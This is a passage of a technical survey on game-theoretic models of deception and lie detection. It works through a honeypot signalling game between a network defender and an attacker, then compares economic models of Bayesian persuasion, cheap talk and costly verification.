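When G = 0, the detector misses lies at the same rate as it raises false alarms. Engineers call this the equal error rate.

Suppose the loop takes 100 milliseconds on average on a real machine and 117 on a honeypot, and that times on both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The attacker can then choose among detectors like these:

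| Alert if the loop takes longer than | α | β | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50% | 96% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 105 ms | 31% | 88% | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 108.5 ms | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 112 ms | 12% | 69% | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| 117 ms | 4% | 50% | 0.46 | −0.46 |

A lower threshold catches more honeypots but also raises more false alarms. Reducing both error rates requires a better test, such as a longer loop. If doubling the loop doubled the 17-millisecond gap without adding noise, a threshold halfway between the averages would give error rates of about 4% each. Pawlick and Zhu suggest that an attacker might still keep the loop short so that the honeypot does not detect the test.

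### How often the receiver guesses wrong

In the middle range of honeypot shares, where the attacker uses the detector, an aggressive detector leads it to act on an alert with probability 1 ÷ (α + β). An honest machine fools it with probability α times that, and a lying machine does so equally often. The attacker's error rate for real machines and honeypots alike is therefore

α ÷ (α + β)

With a conservative detector, the attacker acts on every alert and sometimes disbelieves a message even without one. Call the probability of that s. An honest machine fools the attacker with probability α + (1 − α)s, and a lying one with probability (1 − β)(1 − s). Setting these equal gives s = (1 − α − β) ÷ (2 − α − β), and an error rate of

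(1 − β) ÷ (2 − α − β)

In terms of quality and aggressiveness, both formulas become ½ × [1 − J ÷ (1 + |G|)], where |G| is the size of G regardless of its sign. Three detectors with J = 0.6 compare as follows:

| α | β | G | Attacker's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 25% |

Pawlick and colleagues proposed, based on numerical experiments, that higher quality never hurts the receiver at fixed aggressiveness, and that for a given quality the receiver does best with equal error rates. They left the proofs for later work. Within the middle range, both claims follow from the formula because the error rate decreases with J and increases with |G|.

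They also hold at other honeypot shares. If p is the share of honeypots, an attacker who attacks everything loses 22p per machine compared with one who knows every machine's type. Withdrawing from everything loses 15(1 − p), and using the detector loses the detector's error rate times the sum of those two amounts. The third loss is the smallest exactly in the middle range. In every range, therefore, the attacker's equilibrium loss is the smallest of the three, and a lower error rate never increases it.

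Moving the threshold changes J as well as G, but the advice stays the same. The error rate of an aggressive detector depends only on β ÷ α. If slower times are always stronger evidence of a honeypot, raising the threshold increases that ratio, so the attacker should raise it until G reaches 0. The error rate of a conservative detector depends on (1 − α) ÷ (1 − β), which improves as the threshold falls. In the timing example, the error rate is 20% with a threshold of 108.5 milliseconds, 26% at 105 or 112, and 34% at 100 or 117.

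### Honest messages and correct guesses

The two detectors with a 25% error rate are equally useful to the attacker, but they lead the defender to behave very differently. Pawlick and colleagues calculate the share of honest messages when the attacker gains as much from correctly identifying a real machine as from correctly identifying a honeypot. In the middle range, this share is β ÷ (α + β) for an aggressive detector and (1 − β) ÷ (2 − α − β) for a conservative one. The defender's messages are therefore honest 75% of the time with the aggressive detector (α = 0.3, β = 0.9) and 25% of the time with the conservative one (α = 0.1, β = 0.7).

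The attacker's error rate is the same because the two games differ only in their labels. Swapping the words "active" and "inactive" in the game with the aggressive detector turns every lie into an honest message and every honest message into a lie. If silence is also relabelled as an alert and alerts as silence, the detector alerts on 70% of the new lies and 10% of the new honest messages, which are the conservative detector's rates. An attacker who knows that three quarters of the messages are false learns as much from them as if three quarters were true.

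Someone choosing a detector therefore has to decide whether to aim for correct guesses or honest messages. A conservative detector with α = 0.1 and β = 0.75 has an error rate of 22%, against 25% for the aggressive one above, but only 22% of messages are honest. An attacker should prefer the conservative detector. Pawlick and colleagues mention trust management, where a designer may want machines to be open about their capabilities, as a case in which honesty is a goal in itself. That designer should choose the aggressive detector despite its extra errors. Making it even more aggressive at the same quality would not help, since the honest share falls to 71% with α = 0.4 and β = 1.

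Improving a conservative detector makes the sender less honest. With α at 0.1, raising β from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the honest share from 25% to 18%. Holm (2007) similarly found in *Detection Biases in Bluffing* that better lie detection leads to more lies.

Pawlick and colleagues also state a broader theorem that, with equal stakes, at least half of messages are honest under an aggressive detector and at most half under a conservative one. The theorem covers the middle range of honeypot shares and also the second and fourth ranges, where it can fail because the messages can vary. For example, with equal stakes, 850 real machines and 150 honeypots, all the honeypots and 470 of the real machines could look active. With an aggressive detector (α = 0.3 and β = 0.9), the attacker would still attack everything, and only 47% of messages would be honest.

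The honest share also depends on whether the stakes are equal. With the honeypot game's stakes of 15 and 22, the honest share under the same detector falls from 81% at the lower end of the middle range to 67% at the upper end. More unequal stakes can push it below half. If the attacker gained 60 from a real machine and lost only 10 on a honeypot, a network with 60% honeypots would fall in the second range. The defender could then make every machine look active, and the signal would be honest only for the 40% that are real.

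### When the deceiver gains from a better detector

With 10% honeypots, an attacker whose detector has α = 0.3 and β = 0.9 ignores it and attacks everything. A better detector changes that:

| α | β | What the attacker does | Attacker's payoff per machine | Defender's payoff per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Attacks everything | 11.30 | −8.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | Uses the detector | 11.36 | −7.58 |
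| 0.1 | 0.95 | Uses the detector | 12.00 | −8.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | Uses the detector | 13.03 | −8.69 |
| 0 | 1 | Attacks only real machines | 13.50 | −9.00 |

The defender does best when the detector is only just good enough for the attacker to use. In the third row, for a network of 1,000 machines, the attacker now avoids about 90 of the 100 honeypots, and the defender loses 5 for each, or about 450 in total. But the attacker also mistakenly spares about 86 of the 900 real machines, and the defender gains 11 for each, or about 940. As the detector improves further, the attacker makes fewer of these mistakes, and the defender's advantage disappears once the error rate falls below about 5%.

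Pawlick and colleagues explain the gain by noting that the equilibrium strategies depend on the receiver's payoffs and not on the sender's. The attacker loses 15 for each real machine it spares and gains 22 for each honeypot it avoids. When the detector is barely worth using, these losses and gains are equal, so the attacker spares 22 real machines for every 15 honeypots it avoids. The defender gains 22 × 11 = 242 from the spared machines and loses 15 × 5 = 75 from the avoided honeypots. If the defender valued the two kinds of machine in the same proportion as the attacker, its gains and losses would cancel and better detection could never help it.

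As before, these figures assume that the defender's payoff from an unattacked honeypot is 0. This doesn't affect the −8.50, because the attacker attacks every honeypot in that case. It does affect the −8.01, but the better detector would still help the defender unless that payoff were below about −5.4. A fixed upkeep cost for every honeypot would lower both figures equally.

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate the cues that give a disguise away, because those cues can deter attacks. Pawlick and Zhu wrote in 2017 that a defender sometimes wants to obscure a network imperfectly. This advice applies to a fairly narrow set of networks. The defender does better against an attacker whose detector has α = 0.1 and β = 0.95 than against one with no detector only when between about 7% and 19% of machines are honeypots. When half are honeypots, the same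 detector cuts the defender's payoff from 0.50 to −4.24. A defender unsure of the attacker's stakes or skill would risk a large loss for a gain of at most one point per machine in the table above.

### Mistakes about the rates

The defender's messages change abruptly at G = 0. For a detector with J = 0.6 and equal stakes, the honest share is close to 80% when G is slightly positive and close to 20% when it is slightly negative. At exactly 0, any share between the two is possible in equilibrium. The attacker's error rate stays near 20% throughout.

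Suppose an engineer tries a detector on 100 lies and 100 honest messages and estimates α at 0.22 and β at 0.82. The estimate of G is 0.04, with a standard error of nearly 0.06, so the engineer can't tell whether the detector is aggressive. The prediction of the attacker's accuracy is still usable, but the prediction that messages will be mostly honest is little better than a guess. The incentive behind it is also weak, because if the attacker always followed this detector, an honest machine would fool the attacker 22% of the time and a lying machine 18%.

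The players may also be wrong about α and β. An attacker using an aggressive detector needs to know only their sum, which determines how often to act on an alert. If the attacker believes the sum is 1.2 when the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1, it acts on alerts too rarely. A defender who notices this can lie about every machine and fool the attacker 33% of the time instead of 20%.

A defender who misjudges the attacker's detector can lose much more. Suppose the defender believes that α = 0.3 and β = 0.9, makes 70% of its machines honeypots and makes every machine look inactive. It expects complete deterrence and a payoff of 0.30 per machine. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.95, the attacker attacks whenever there is an alert, and the defender gets −2.49. Full deterrence would have required 87% honeypots. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep the quality of its detector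 secret, but the model does not allow this. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) treats the true-positive rates as the receiver's private information, but in a different game where the sender's type can be any number in an interval.

### Different rates for different lies

Zhang and colleagues say they give both kinds of lie the same true-positive rate for simplicity. The timing test responds to the machine's type, not to lies, so its true-positive rates for the two kinds are equal only at 108.5 milliseconds, where G = 0.

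This changes the advice about thresholds. The defender can no longer influence the evidence by choosing what to say, so it can describe all machines alike while the attacker follows the test. The attacker's payoffs are then:

| Threshold | 28% honeypots, test reacts to lies | 28% honeypots, test reacts to machine type | 60% honeypots, test reacts to lies | 60% honeypots, test reacts to machine type |
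|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 ms | 6.42 | 6.76 | 1.04 | 2.63 |
| 108.5 ms | 7.45 | 7.45 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 112 ms | 6.42 | 7.66 | 1.04 | 1.24 |

If the detector tests for machine type, the attacker should set a high threshold when honeypots are scarce, to avoid sparing too many real machines, and a low one when honeypots are common. Equal error rates are best regardless of the share of honeypots only if the detector reacts to lies and does so equally well for both types of machine. Before relying on this rule, a modeller should measure the detector's error rates separately for disguised and undisguised machines of each type.

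A detector that reacts to lies may still catch one disguise more easily than the other. Suppose that 28% of machines are honeypots, α is 0.3 for every honest message, and β is 0.9 for disguised honeypots but only 0.8 for disguised real machines. Solving the indifference conditions again shows that the attacker spares 24% of real machines and attacks 29% of honeypots, instead of 25% of each. The better disguise for real machines therefore helps the honeypots and slightly harms the real machines, because the attacker now acts more often on alerts about inactive machines and less often on alerts about active ones. A false alert about an active machine is what saves an honest real machine from attack. The defender's payoff falls from −4.87 to −4.91. Improving the honeypots' disguise by the same amount would raise it to −4.60.

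### When the sender can change the rates

Neither player controls the probability of an alert in this model, but a defender could lower β by writing a better program for simulating activity, or raise α by planting signs of tampering on undisguised machines, such as clues that make real machines look like traps. With 28% honeypots, α = 0.3 and β = 0.9, lowering β to 0.8 for both disguises raises the attacker's error rate from 25% to 27% and improves the defender's payoff from −4.87 to −4.66. Raising α to 0.4 instead raises the error rate to 31% and improves the payoff to −4.33. If the two changes cost the same, making undisguised machines look suspicious is the better investment.

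A receiver who expects such tampering should not rely on rates measured without it. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies an adversary who can distort a detector's input but incurs a penalty for doing so. A detector designed without accounting for the adversary catches fewer intruders, and its detection rate falls to zero as the penalty disappears. A detector designed to account for the distortion performs better, but still worse than it would without distortion.

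The best test may then include deliberate mistakes. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, consider a receiver who wants to approve only candidates above some standard, but the candidates can secretly falsify their results at a cost. Her best test sets a stricter standard than the one she cares about, and gives candidates who fall short some chance of approval so that they have less reason to cheat.

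## Predicting whether better detection makes senders lie less

In the honeypot game, improving a conservative detector makes the defender lie more often. Other models of detectable lies give different results, and in one of them lying can disappear. The differences come mainly from three modelling choices: whether the sender can commit to a rule for sending messages, whether the players have any interest in common, and whether checking a message lowers the receiver's payoff. The number of types also matters. The detectors in most of these models never give false alerts (α = 0), so a better detector is one with a higher β.

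### A sender who commits in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a sender who, before learning its type, announces a binding rule for sending messages. Economists call a game with this kind of commitment Bayesian persuasion.

Suppose a seller has 300 products, 100 good and 200 bad, and wants to sell as many as possible. The buyer buys a product if the probability that it is good is at least 50%. Without further information, that probability is one third, so the buyer would buy nothing. The seller commits to a rule for labelling products "good" or "bad".

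With no detector, a seller who labelled honestly would sell 100 products. The seller does better by also labelling half of the bad products "good". The buyer is then just willing to buy all 200 products labelled "good", 100 of which are bad. The buyer's gains from the good products equal its losses from the bad ones, so it is no better off than if it had bought nothing.

Suppose that β = 25%. If the seller kept the same rule, the detector would expose 25 of the 100 mislabelled products, and a product labelled "good" without an alert would be good 57% of the time. The buyer would gain from that, but the seller has no reason to make its labels more convincing than necessary, so it mislabels 133 bad products instead. The detector exposes 33 of them, leaving 100 bad and 100 good products labelled "good" without an alert, and the buyer is no better off than before. When β = 50%, the seller mislabels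 all 200 bad products, with the same result.

| β | Bad products labelled "good" | Good products labelled "bad" | Sales out of 300 | Buyer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 60% | 95% | 24% | 186 | 71% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 160 | 80% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% | 127 | 91% |

Detection does nothing for the buyer below a cutoff equal to 1 minus the ratio of the prior odds of a good product to the odds at which the buyer starts to buy. Here that is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%. If only 10% of products were good, the cutoff would be 89%, and if 45% were good, it would be 18%. A detector is therefore least useful to the receiver who is hardest to persuade. A buyer who had to pay for a detector should buy one above the cutoff or none at all.

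Above the cutoff, the seller starts to label good products "bad" so that it can sell bad products under the same label. An honest label never triggers an alert, so these bad products are sure to sell if the buyer is willing to buy products labelled "bad". To persuade the buyer, the seller has to put good products under the label too. It loses no sales by mislabelling them, because an alert on a product labelled "bad" proves that the product is good, and the buyer buys it.

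Under this rule with β = 75%, the seller labels 47 good products and 187 bad ones "good". The detector exposes 140 of the bad ones, leaving 47 good and 47 bad products without an alert. The seller labels 53 good products and 13 bad ones "bad", and the detector gives an alert for 40 of the good ones, leaving 13 of each without an alert. The buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing any product without an alert, and refuses only the 140 exposed bad products. If the seller had labelled everything "good", the buyer would have refused 150.

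False alerts change this result only slightly. If β is 25% and the detector also gives an alert for 3% of honest labels, the seller sells 194 products instead of 200, because the buyer now refuses a few good ones. The buyer still gains nothing. A detector that revealed the product's type 25% of the time, whatever the label, would raise the buyer's correct decisions from 67% to 75%, because the seller could not influence when it worked.

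### When a committed sender misleads at all

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, examine the same kind of commitment without a detector, mostly for a receiver who tries to guess the sender's type. They sort the sender's rules by structure. A fully revealing rule gives every type its own message. Under "truthful information hiding", each type has one message that it always sends, but some types share a message. Under "misinformation", a type randomizes between messages and shares at least one of them with another type.

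They prove that if one player's gain is always the other's loss, the sender reveals nothing. They also prove that if the sender's expected payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief, the sender does best by revealing either everything or nothing.

With two types, the second result is visible on a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the probability that the receiver assigns to one of the types. The receiver guesses one type below 50% and the other above it, so the graph consists of two straight lines. If the lines meet at 50%, they form a V, an upside-down V or a single line. With a V, the sender gains by telling the truth, which moves the belief to 0% or 100%. With an upside-down V, it does best by leaving the belief unchanged. Misinformation can benefit the sender only if the graph has a jump, as it does for the seller, who goes from no sale to a sale when the buyer's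 belief reaches 50%. The seller then randomizes so that the buyer's belief is exactly 50% for as many products as possible.

So a modeller can often tell from the payoffs whether a committed sender has any use for misinformation. Misinformation in this sense is not quite the same as lying, though. The seller could get the same 200 sales using only true labels, by labelling all the good products and half the bad ones "good or bad", and the rest "bad". This rule still mixes the types by randomizing.

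### How a committed sender can make detection useless

That vague label also never triggers an alert, because it is never false, so the seller sells 200 products at any β. Min and Ederer point out that detection then has no effect on either player's payoff.

Vague language is not even necessary if there are more than two types. Suppose that 90 products are good, 30 are fair and 180 are bad, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the buyer buys if the expected value is at least 0.5. The seller could use this rule:

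| Label | Products that carry it | Expected value | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | 90 good, 90 bad | 0.5 | Buys |
| "Bad" | 30 fair | 0.5 | Buys |
| "Good" | 90 bad | 0 | Refuses |

Every label is a lie, so an alert is equally likely for every product and the buyer learns nothing from one. The seller sells 210 products, as many as it could without a detector, even if β is 100%. Min and Ederer prove that detection does not affect payoffs whenever there are at least three types and the receiver chooses between two actions. The result requires that the sender can commit to such a code and that the receiver learns it.

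With two types and more than two actions, weak detection still does the sender no harm if the receiver would initially take the lowest or the highest action. But for some priors in between, any detection at all lowers the sender's payoff.

### When the rule binds only some of the time

Few senders can commit fully to a rule for what they will say. Min and Ederer therefore also consider a sender who is bound by the rule with some probability and is otherwise free to say anything. The receiver cannot tell whether the sender was bound.

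Lies about good products require almost full commitment. They work by making the label "bad" persuasive, but a seller free to choose would then put it on every bad product, and the buyer would stop trusting it. With the original 300 products, Min and Ederer's formulas imply that the rule has to bind at least 93% of the time for these lies to occur at any β between 50% and 100%. With less commitment, the seller labels everything "good" once β passes 50%, and the buyer gains from each further improvement.

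Weaker commitment can also make a better detector harmful to the receiver. Suppose the rule binds the seller a third of the time. If the buyer accepted products labelled "good", a free seller would put that label on every bad product, so at least 133 of the 200 bad products would carry it. When β is below 25%, more than 100 of these would escape detection and outnumber the good products, so the buyer refuses everything labelled "good". The seller can then sell only by labelling good products "bad" and hoping for an alert, which proves that they are good. Just below β = 25%, the buyer identifies a quarter of the good products this way, refuses everything else, and is right about 75% of the time.

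At β = 25%, the label "good" becomes just persuasive enough to sell. The seller switches to it, and the share of the buyer's decisions that are correct falls to 67%. It does not return to 75% until β reaches 62.5%. If the rule never binds and the players are in the seller's best equilibrium, the drop happens at β = 50% and is larger, from 83% to 67%.

The fall depends on having only two types. With three, an alert on the label "bad" would not prove that a product was good, so the seller would have less reason to seek an alert.

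### Detection as a deterrent in cheap talk

Without commitment, a sender can no longer adjust its overall credibility, and the question becomes whether this particular lie is worth the risk.

Dziuda and Salas study this case in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), with a sender who always wants the receiver's estimate of its type to be as high as possible. Sadakane and Tam describe the equilibrium in *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (2022): low types falsely claim to be high types, while middle and high types tell the truth. After an alert, the receiver knows only that the sender is one of the low types, so a middle type who lied would risk being mistaken for a low type.

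An example shows how the cutoffs move. Let the types be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the sender's payoff equal the receiver's estimate. Types below some cutoff t lie, and claim to be above a higher cutoff h. Two conditions fix these numbers:

- A sender of type t must be indifferent between honesty, which yields t, and lying, which yields t/2 after an alert and h otherwise. So t = βt/2 + (1 − β)h.
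- The receiver's estimate must be h after every claim above h that comes without an alert, or liars would all choose the claims with the highest estimates. For this to hold across all such claims, h = 1 − t.

Together they give t = 2(1 − β) ÷ (4 − 3β):

| β | Senders who lie | Liars claim to be above | Receiver's average squared error, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46% | 0.54 | 88% |
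| 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 70% |
| 75% | 29% | 0.71 | 40% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.85 | 13% |

Lying falls steadily, and the receiver gains from even a weak detector. Both results are the opposite of what happens with a committed seller.

The equilibrium depends on the receiver's off-path beliefs. When β = 50%, nobody falsely claims to be 0.5, so an alert after that claim never occurs in equilibrium. If the receiver took such an alert as a sign of a very high type, low types would say "0.5" hoping to trigger one. They have no reason to do so if the receiver instead infers a low type, as after any other alert. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas impose two assumptions on off-path beliefs, and restrict the environment, to obtain a single informative equilibrium. The prediction that lying falls therefore depends partly on how they choose among equilibria.

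Min and Ederer present the contrast between their model and Dziuda and Salas's as one of commitment versus cheap talk, but the models also differ in the number of types. With only good and bad products and no commitment, a seller calls every bad product "good" at any β above 50%. If the detector exposes the lie, buyers learn that the product is bad, which leaves the seller no worse off than telling the truth. Deterrence requires intermediate types, who would lose by being mistaken for the lowest type.

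### Partly shared interests

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) models a sender and receiver whose preferences partly agree. Complete honesty can then be an equilibrium even when β is below 50%. If senders can make only precise claims, complete honesty is possible at β = 100% and over some intermediate range, but not when β is just below 100%. Over part of the range, better detection therefore worsens the receiver's best possible outcome.

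Crawford and Sobel's setting helps explain this odd pattern. Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The sender's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's estimate and the one it wants, so honesty gives it a loss of 0.01.

If every sender is honest, alerts are off-path, so the receiver may believe almost anything after one. Suppose the receiver's estimate after a lie claiming m is y if there is an alert, which happens with probability β, and m otherwise. The sender most tempted to lie wants an estimate between m and y, and its expected loss from lying is β(1 − β)(y − m)². Honesty remains an equilibrium if this loss is at least 0.01. Since the receiver can always choose a y at least 0.5 away from m, complete honesty is possible whenever β(1 − β) is at least 0.04, which holds for β between about 4% and 96%.

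It fails at β = 99%. A sender whose number is 0 wants the estimate 0.1. If an alert after "0.1" led to an estimate near 0, this sender would lose nothing by lying and might get the estimate it wants. To deter this lie, the estimate after the alert has to be well above 0.1. But then some sender with a higher number wants that estimate, and can almost certainly get it by saying "0.1" and triggering the alert.

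These are the best equilibria for the receiver, but the beliefs behind them can be hard to accept. When β is 10%, the receiver must respond to an alert after "0.5" with an estimate below 0.17 or above 0.83. Since everyone knows that the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.1, the obvious guess is 0.4. With that guess, a liar who triggers an alert does no worse than an honest sender, so complete honesty fails at every β below 100%. A modeller who predicts honesty from this kind of model should be able to explain why the receiver would draw such an extreme conclusion.

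Vague claims have the opposite effect here from the one they have in the committed seller's case. Balbuzanov finds that allowing them makes complete honesty possible for every sufficiently high β, which removes the gap below 100%.

### When checking costs something

A detector that works automatically keeps working even if nobody lies. But if each check takes effort, as watching does for the bully, the receiver will stop checking messages it already trusts, so some lying must persist for checking to be worth the effort.

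In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver sees the sender's claim and decides whether to pay a known cost c to learn if it is true. The sender always wants a higher estimate, and the receiver's loss is its squared error plus what it spends on checks. In one of their examples, types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c is 25/288, or about 0.087:

- Types above 1/2 truthfully claim to be above 1/2.
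- Types below 1/4 make the same claim falsely.
- Types between 1/4 and 1/2 truthfully say so, and the receiver never checks them.

A third of the senders who claim a type above 1/2 are liars. Their average type is 1/8, compared with 3/4 for the honest ones, so a check is worth 1/3 × 2/3 × (3/4 − 1/8)² = 25/288. This equals the cost of checking, so the receiver is willing to check at random. The receiver's estimate of the type is 13/24 after an unchecked high claim and 3/8 after the middle claim. If the sender's payoff equals this estimate, the receiver has to check 40% of high claims, because a liar then gets 0.6 × 13/24 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 3/8, the same as from the middle claim.

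The receiver can do better if high types state their exact type and each low type imitates one of them. Sadakane and Tam show that the best equilibrium for the receiver then has the same three intervals, with a middle interval of length 2√c. Their equations give these results:

| Cost of a check | Senders who lie | Senders whose claim is never checked | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5.7% | 80% | 0.075 |
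| 0.09 | 7.8% | 60% | 0.054 |
| 0.04 | 7.4% | 40% | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 20% | 0.009 |

Without any checks, the loss would be 0.083. As checking becomes easier, lying first rises and then falls towards zero. It rises because more claims become worth checking, and a claim is worth checking only if a few of the senders who make it are lying. The receiver gains throughout, so lying can rise even as the receiver becomes better informed.

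This gain comes entirely from middle types not risking a false claim, because in the best equilibrium the value of each check exactly equals its cost. Sadakane and Tam therefore find that the receiver does better with a test of the claim than with an equally costly test that reveals the sender's type. At a cost of 0.04, the receiver's loss would be 0.040 with the type-revealing test. A sender who expects the test to reveal its type cannot be mistaken for a worse type, so it has no reason to avoid a false claim. The ranking is the opposite under commitment, where the seller could neutralize a weak test of its labels but not a weak test of its products.

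Checking cannot help a receiver whose initial opinion of the sender is too high. Liars gain only if an unchecked claim raises the receiver's estimate above the average type. If that average is already close to 1, the estimate can exceed it only when liars are so rare that no check is worth making. When c = 0.16, for example, checking is possible only if the average type is below 0.8.

### What the receiver makes of an unexpected claim

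Sadakane and Tam support their equilibria by having the receiver assume the worst after any unexpected claim. In the example with c = 25/288, a sender of type 0.49 gets only 3/8 by claiming to be between 1/4 and 1/2. The sender would rather say "0.49", but the receiver would then believe the sender is type 0.

Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, assumes the opposite, that the receiver believes an unexpected claim. One justification is that senders occasionally let the truth slip. Shaver also assumes that only the receiver knows the cost of checking, as when a politician does not know how easily voters will find a fact-check, and that all types who lie do so in the same way. In any equilibrium where messages affect the receiver's actions, types above a threshold tell the truth and types below it imitate them. Apart from a borderline case, liars make every claim that truthful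 senders make, and the receiver sometimes checks each one, so there is no longer a protected middle claim.

In an example with three equally common sender types, 0, 1/3 and 1, the cost of a check is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. If both lower types claim to be 1, the receiver's estimate is 4/9 without a check and 1/6 after catching a lie. The middle type can get 1/3 by telling the truth, so it lies only if the chance of a check is at most 40%. The receiver gains 0.154 from a check, so the chance stays that low only if the maximum cost is at least 0.386. Another equilibrium, in which the middle type is honest and the lowest type divides its lies between "1/3" and "1", exists if the maximum cost is below 0.75. As the maximum cost falls, the share of senders who lie therefore drops from two thirds to one third, and between 0.386 and 0.75 either outcome is possible.

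Beyond some point, better detection stops reducing how often senders lie. Shaver finds that the lowest type keeps lying as the maximum cost of checking approaches zero. By then the receiver checks nearly every claim and is almost never misled, so the frequency of lies is a poor measure of the harm they do.

Because the cost of checking varies, Shaver's receiver also gains from the checks directly, by making them when the cost is low. Deterrence can make checks more informative too. When the middle type is honest, the remaining liars may be almost entirely of the lowest type, so catching one changes the receiver's estimate more.

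Both models assume that the receiver cannot promise to check. *Communication with strategic fact-checking*, by Aleksandr Levkun, lets a separate fact-checker make that promise. According to Sadakane and Tam, the fact-checker does best by checking everything if the cost of checking is low and nothing if it is high.

### Choosing among the models

The modeller's hardest decision is usually whether to assume that the sender can commit to a signalling rule. It helps to ask whether the receiver could discover a single breach of that rule. A firm whose labelling policy can be audited comes close to commitment. An attacker who poses as an ordinary user does not, and neither does a defender whose honeypot software attackers never see.

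Both sides can find examples in politics. Min and Ederer mention that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose as fact-checking increased, while Sadakane and Tam cite research by Nyhan and Reifler and by Lim in which fact-checking made politicians lie less. A politician can hardly commit to a rule for lying, which favours the cheap-talk models. However, a rise in lying would also fit Sadakane and Tam's model while checking is still expensive.

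| Model | Can the sender commit? | Shared interests | Checking | Beliefs after unexpected events | Effect of better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and Ederer, two types | Yes | None | Free and automatic | Do not matter | More lying about bad types; the receiver gains only above a cutoff |
| Min and Ederer, vague messages or at least three types | Yes | None | Free and automatic | Do not matter | No effect on payoffs |
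| Min and Ederer, weak commitment | Sometimes | None | Free and automatic | An alert proves the type | The receiver can lose when β crosses a threshold |
| Dziuda and Salas | No | None | Free and automatic | Two added assumptions | Fewer types lie |
| Balbuzanov | No | Some | Free and automatic | Extreme enough to deter lies | Complete honesty becomes possible, but with precise claims not just below 100% |
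| Sadakane and Tam | No | None | Known cost | The worst type sent the claim | Lying rises, then falls towards zero |
| Shaver | No | None | Private cost | The claim is true | Middle types stop lying; the lowest type does not |

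## Modelling lies of different sizes, costly lies and repeated contact

The two-type detector model treats all lies alike, which is enough when the receiver only needs to know whether a machine is real. A drone that navigates by GPS needs a finer model, because a false position may be off by ten metres or ten kilometres. The two-type model also covers only one message and one response from a single receiver, but an intruder may move through a network for months, and malware tries thousands of devices. Economists and security researchers have models for all of these cases. Each needs additional parameters, so it makes sense to add only the features that a problem requires.

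### How much a biased sender can convey for free

This example uses the same Crawford and Sobel setting, with squared losses and every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. The sender's bias, the amount by which it wants the receiver's estimate to be too high, is now 0.05.

The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver believed such reports, the sender would add 0.05. It can credibly report an interval that contains the number. A sender on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between them, so the estimate it wants, the border plus 0.05, must lie halfway between the receiver's two estimates, which are the midpoints of the intervals. If the lower interval has length L₁ and the upper has length L₂, the halfway point is the border plus (L₂ − L₁)/4, so each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2.

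Three intervals of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 add up to 1 when L is 0.133. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, so three is the maximum:

| Sender's number | Receiver's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A sender whose number is 0.133 wants an estimate of 0.183, which is equally far from the estimates 0.067 and 0.300. A sender is always tempted to claim the next interval up, so the intervals widen towards the top, which makes the next estimate too high to be attractive.

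There is also an equilibrium with two intervals, divided at 0.4, and another with only one. The receiver's average squared error is 0.016 with three intervals, 0.023 with two and 0.083 with one. The maximum number of intervals falls as the bias grows, from seven at a bias of 0.01 to two at 0.1, and free messages convey nothing once the bias reaches 0.25.

This model is still cheap talk, so it can't measure the size of a lie. Measuring that requires messages with a literal meaning and a sender who has some reason to use them truthfully.

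### Why senders exaggerate when lying is costly

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, keeps Crawford and Sobel's setting but makes the sender pay more the further its claim is from the truth. The cost may come from random audits, from the work of falsifying records or from a dislike of lying. In the simplest version, the sender's total loss is

(estimate − number − b)² + k × (claim − number)²

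where b is the bias and k is the intensity of the lying cost.

Suppose that every sender makes a different claim, so that the receiver can work out the number behind it. A slightly higher claim brings the estimate closer to what the sender wants but costs more. Zhang and Zhu, who use the same formula in a security model, balance the two effects and solve the resulting differential equation. The exaggeration in a claim is then

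(b/k) × (1 − e^(−k × claim ÷ b))

With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, this starts at zero and soon levels off near 0.1. The receiver corrects for it by subtraction:

| Claim | Exaggeration | Receiver's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The receiver's correction forces senders to exaggerate. A sender whose number is 0.4 claims 0.5, and the receiver correctly infers 0.4. If the sender truthfully claimed 0.4, the receiver would discount the claim to 0.30, and the sender's loss would rise from 0.007 to 0.022. Nearly all senders therefore take a loss on exaggerations that deceive nobody, much as productive workers in Spence's model take a loss on schooling that teaches them nothing.

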